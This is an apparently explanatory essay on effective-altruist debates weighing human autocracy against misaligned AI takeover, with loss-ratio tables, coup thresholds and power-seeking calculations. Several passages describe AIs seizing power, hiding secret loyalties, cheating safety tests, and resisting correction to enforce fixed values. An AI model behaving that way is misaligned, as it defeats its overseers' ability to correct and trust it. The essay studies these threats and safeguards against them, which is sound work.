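MacAskill has changed his estimate twice. In his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to close to 10% after coming across some of the arguments in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, then lowered it slightly after analysing them in more depth, to the 5–10% he published in August 2025. Philosophical arguments raised the estimate at least fivefold in about three years, so it could easily move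 that far again.

This new optimism should apply less to human autocracy, because MacAskill and Moorhouse's hopes rest mainly on moral trade, which mostly disappears when only a few people hold power. Someone who shares their reasoning could think that a free society would achieve 8% of the possible value and an autocracy 1% or less.

A commenter on the EA Forum came closer to a direct comparison in 2024. They guessed that human control of the future would be perhaps four times as good as AI control, and that their own control would be maybe three times as good as human control in general. They worried that training might give AIs bizarre or narrowly commercial values, and thought other humans who reflected carefully might reach conclusions like theirs. They admitted that their list of reasons wasn't very strong. Another participant asked why "human" was the category that mattered, since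 near-future AIs will have learned from twenty-first-century culture, as the commenter had, while a twelfth-century human knew nothing of it.

"Human control" in that comment seems to mean control by humanity in general. Multiplying the two figures makes the commenter's own rule 12 times as good as AI control, but this relies on the commenter's opinion of their own values. The fourfold figure may be a better guide for other rulers. On a linear view without trade, a random ruler is as good in expectation as an equal division of power, and so about four times as good as an AI. That figure would be too high for the people who actually seize power if their values are worse than average.

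Greenblatt also considers human control more valuable than control by AIs that seized it, and thinks a misaligned takeover would probably destroy a large fraction of the future's value. He gives a number for a narrower case, in which two minds are both trying to create good experiences. By the standards of one, the other might easily produce 100 times less value from the same computing power. If that were true of you and a benevolent dictator, a universe devoted entirely to the dictator's idea of goodness would score about 0.01 by your standards. But Greenblatt expects humans who reflect carefully to agree substantially, and expects notably less agreement between himself and AIs, so he would presumably apply the figure more readily to AIs than to people.

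Part of his case for human control depends on many people having a say. He imagines that people with 10% of all wealth want to use vast amounts of computing power for good, while the rest compete for status by buying fancier land on Earth or the coolest-looking stars. The altruists could then buy most of the computing power cheaply. They couldn't do this under a status-seeking dictator, because nobody else would have anything to buy the computing power with.

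One commenter on Davidson's essay for Forethought expected human and AI takeovers to lead to fairly similar ranges of outcomes, partly because they were more sceptical than most about the average person's values. They gave no number, but their view suggests a retained-value ratio near 1.

### Turning a ratio into a loss

These guesses can be converted into loss ratios only for a given value of H. If human autocracy is k times as good as AI takeover, then A = H / k and

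loss ratio = (1 − H / k) / (1 − H).

The table applies this to the commenter's two figures, and to an AI that leaves nothing of value.

| Value under autocracy (H) | Autocracy 4 times as good | Autocracy 12 times as good | AI leaves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.008 | 1.009 | 1.010 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.92 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 4.00 | 4.67 | 5.00 |

A fourfold difference therefore means a loss ratio of only 1.08 if H is 0.1, but 4 if H is 0.8. The loss ratio changes much less along a row than down a column. Most published guesses are about how many times better one outcome is than the other, but we most need an estimate of H.

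MacAskill's estimates roughly indicate how high H might be on his mixture of moral views. If autocracy were as good as the average future in which humanity survives, the loss ratio would be below about 1.01 on his old estimate and at most 1.11 on his new one. The two losses would then be nearly equal, measured against a best feasible future.

If the realistic alternative is worth 0.08, how much worse AI takeover is than autocracy depends on how autocracy compares with that alternative. Suppose AI takeover is worth a quarter as much as autocracy. If autocracy is worth 0.01, the loss from AI takeover is 1.11 times the loss from autocracy. If autocracy is worth 0.04, it is 1.75 times. So whether MacAskill's optimism should extend to dictators matters more in practice than the choice between his old estimate and his new one.

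Some other estimates matter only on certain moral views. Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's notes on fatalities that he doesn't think the number of deaths in an AI takeover is very important for deciding what to do. This makes sense on a linear view, but on an easygoing view the survival of a few billion people with good lives could be most of what matters.

### The "tenth as bad" argument

In April 2025, Davidson posted a summary of Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, which he had written with Finnveden and Hadshar. He added that even if human takeover were a tenth as bad as AI takeover, the case for working on coups would be strong because so few people were doing so. He used that figure as a concession to people who think AI takeover is far worse. He himself leans towards thinking that human takeover would be worse.

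A reader in the Forethought discussion replied that the concession undermines the case completely. Much of the risk of AI takeover comes from competition between companies and countries, which pushes them to build powerful systems before they know how to control them. A dictator might end that race. If his rule would reduce the future's value by 10% and AI takeover would reduce it by about 100%, then anyone who thinks AI takeover is more than 10% likely should favor making a human takeover more likely. The reader suggested that, on those numbers, a coup might be the best thing that could happen to humanity.

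The general version of this argument is simple. Suppose a human takeover replaces the normal course of events, which has a chance q of ending in AI takeover and otherwise goes well. The human takeover is an improvement if

q > 1 / loss ratio.

The threshold is 10% with a loss ratio of 10, 25% with a ratio of 4, and about 92% with a ratio of 1.08. If the losses are nearly equal, a coup makes sense only as a way to avoid an almost certain AI takeover, and it never makes sense if human autocracy is the greater loss.

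But the losses have to be nearly equal when each takeover is compared with the realistic alternative. If that alternative is worth 0.08, autocracy 0.04 and AI takeover 0.01, then AI takeover loses 1.75 times as much as autocracy, and the threshold is 57%. Someone who thinks AI takeover is 70% likely would have a reason to prefer the dictator, even though both outcomes lose at least 96% of what was possible. Measuring the losses against the best feasible future would give a ratio of 1.03 and an incorrect threshold of 97%.

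### Which futures would a coup replace?

The 10% threshold also assumes that a human takeover would replace futures with AI takeover and futures with no takeover in proportion to how likely they are. Finnveden thinks it would mostly replace futures with no takeover. Anyone who attempts an AI-enabled coup has to trust AIs to seize power for them, and can't easily use humans to keep those AIs under control, because most humans would oppose the plan. Misaligned AIs could keep the power for themselves. If the AIs hand it to the coup leader instead, alignment was probably going well, so AI takeover would have been unlikely without the coup.

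Imagine 100 possible worlds with an attempted coup in each. In 30 of them the AIs are disloyal and will take over if nobody interferes. In the other 70 they are loyal, so the coup succeeds. Suppose the coup leader also somehow ends up in charge in three of the 30 disloyal worlds. Then only three of the 73 human takeovers, or 4%, happen where the AIs would otherwise have taken over. This is well below the 10% threshold, even though the chance of AI takeover was 30%.

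The result changes if a dictator would end the race, and the race would otherwise have eventually produced disloyal AIs in some of the 70 worlds where they are loyal now. If it would have done so in ten of them, then 13 of the 73 human takeovers replace an AI takeover. That is 18%, so the coups look worthwhile again to someone who thinks human takeover is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover.

Finnveden agreed that the remaining risk of AI takeover would be much lower after a successful coup, partly because the race inside that country would be over and partly because the AIs had just passed up a chance to take power. Another participant was unconvinced. The international race might stay just as reckless, and misaligned AIs that had found it useful to work through a human in one country might keep doing so until they were stronger. This participant also argued that a society that failed to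 prevent a coup had probably neglected basic alignment work too, since almost nobody wants a coup and there are practical ways to prevent one, some of which also protect against AI takeover.

Finnveden answered that AI would have to be very capable before such a coup was possible. A country with a big lead could probably end the international race soon afterwards, and a leader willing to overthrow his own government would presumably be willing to do so. He accepted that this argument fails if the race between countries is close. The objection about neglected safety measures is serious, because a successful coup would show both that the AIs had obeyed someone and that nobody had been checking them properly, and it is hard to say which should count for more.

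### Safeguards against both

In a longer reply in the same Forethought discussion, a participant, apparently Davidson, accepted that people should be very cautious about reducing the risk of human takeover in ways that make AI takeover more likely. But he doubted that this conflict is common. If the winner of the AI race could become a dictator, everyone has more reason to race, because winning brings personal power and losing means total defeat. Misaligned AIs could also "divide and rule" by helping greedy humans gain power while increasing their own influence, which he believes is how the conquistadors succeeded. Rules that stop people from seizing power would block this strategy.

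Coup attempts could also cause AI takeovers. A plotter might train an AI to hide its loyalties and cheat on safety tests, put one company's systems throughout the military, or carry out an AI's plan without fully understanding it. This risk could reverse the result again in the example with 100 worlds. Suppose human takeover loses one unit of value and AI takeover loses ten. Replacing 13 AI takeovers with human takeovers saves 117 units. But if coup attempts also put humans in power in 53 of the 60 worlds that would otherwise have had no takeover, and accidentally hand power to AIs in the other seven, they lose 123 units.

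Many safeguards work against both dangers. Alignment audits can check for both an AI's own hidden goals and secret loyalty to a person. Good security stops anyone, human or AI, from tampering with a model's weights. Measures that make it hard for a company's staff to insert a secret loyalty also make it hard for a misaligned AI to pass its goals on to its successors, which Davidson thinks could be crucial. Clear rules about what AI may do in government and the military make those systems harder for people or AIs to abuse. These safeguards are worth having whichever outcome is worse, so the loss ratio hardly matters for them.

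Davidson was less sure about transparency, which here means publishing what AI systems can do and what companies use large amounts of computing power for. Someone who trusted one company to win the race and solve alignment might worry that transparency would hinder it. Davidson thinks no company deserves this much trust.

The clearest conflict is over whether to merge all advanced AI development into one central project. Davidson guesses that this would make AI takeover less likely and human takeover more likely. Suppose it cut the chance of AI takeover from 30% to 25% but raised the chance of human autocracy from 10% to 20%. The project would then be worthwhile only if AI takeover were more than twice as great a loss as human autocracy. The estimates do affect this decision, because the project is worthwhile at a loss ratio of 4 but not at 1.08.

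Another possible conflict concerns what values to give AI. One commenter suggested training AIs to have a sense of their proper purpose and to resist anyone who tries to subvert it, so that no plotter could get a fully obedient system. Another replied that an AI with fixed values might be impossible to correct if those values turned out to be terrible, and might take over to enforce them. An AI that refuses to help with coups is less useful to a dictator, but it may also be harder for developers to control.

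Politics could also undermine the shared safeguards. One commenter described a cynical scenario in which leaders respond to the threat of a coup by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies and racing faster against China. Another pointed out that this amounts to staging a coup before someone else does.

How much attention coups deserve also depends on how likely they are. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview with Davidson, mentions an estimated 10% chance of a coup over the next 30 years. This is another personal judgement, and it covers coups in general, so lasting, worldwide autocracy should be less likely.

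### Should you seek power yourself?

If the target is narrow and other people won't come to share your values, nearly everyone else's ideal future is almost worthless by your standards. The obvious way to get a good future is then to gain as much power as you can. This conclusion is uncomfortable because the argument began with the dangers of letting one person rule.

MacAskill and Moorhouse respond in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* by comparing what one person could achieve with and without broad moral convergence. Suppose there is no convergence, you have a billionth of all power, and the future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be if you had all of it. A very successful career might multiply your power by 100. The future would then be worth a millionth of the maximum, so you would have gained roughly

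0.000001 − 0.00000001 ≈ 0.000001.

Now suppose humans and AIs broadly converge. Humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the future is worth 10% of the maximum if it does, so its expected value is 0.08. To match the gain from seeking power, you would need to raise the chance of survival by one in 100,000, or the value of the future given survival by slightly more than one in a million. MacAskill thinks someone who devoted their life to either aim could achieve more than that. The future is worth much more if minds converge, so a small improvement to it can be worth more than a large increase in your small share of power.

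He also gives a reason he considers much more debatable. If there is no convergence, he expects his values after reflection to be closer to common sense and less concerned with filling the universe, so less would be at stake for him.

The calculation works best for someone who gives both possibilities a reasonable chance. A person who is 99% sure there will be no convergence would need to do about 100 times as much good in the remaining 1% of cases. That means raising the chance of survival by about one in 1,000, which few people could achieve in a lifetime. The comparison also assumes that a perfect future matters equally in both cases. This raises the same problem of common units as averaging across moral views.

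A commenter on the Forethought summary gave a more practical reply. Only one person or small group can win a struggle for total power, so your own chance is tiny, and your supposed allies may betray you. The commenter therefore argued that cooperating with everyone else to prevent a coup is a better strategy.

The EA Forum commenter's numbers show how much the temptation to seize power depends on a narrow target. Suppose human control is worth 1, your own control is worth 3, and a failed attempt leads to AI takeover, worth 0.25. Even by your own standards, the attempt would be better than leaving humanity in control only if its chance of success was above about 27%. If the target were so narrow that your own control was worth 1,000, a chance of less than one in 1,000 would be enough.

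MacAskill and Moorhouse's answer is also weakest for the people who could stage a coup. They make an exception for anyone who can enormously multiply their own power, which might include the head of a leading AI company. If there is no convergence, a 1% chance of total power is worth 0.01 by that person's standards, or 10,000 times the gain from the successful career in the example. To do as much good under broad convergence without seizing power, that person would have to raise humanity's chance of survival by ten percentage points.
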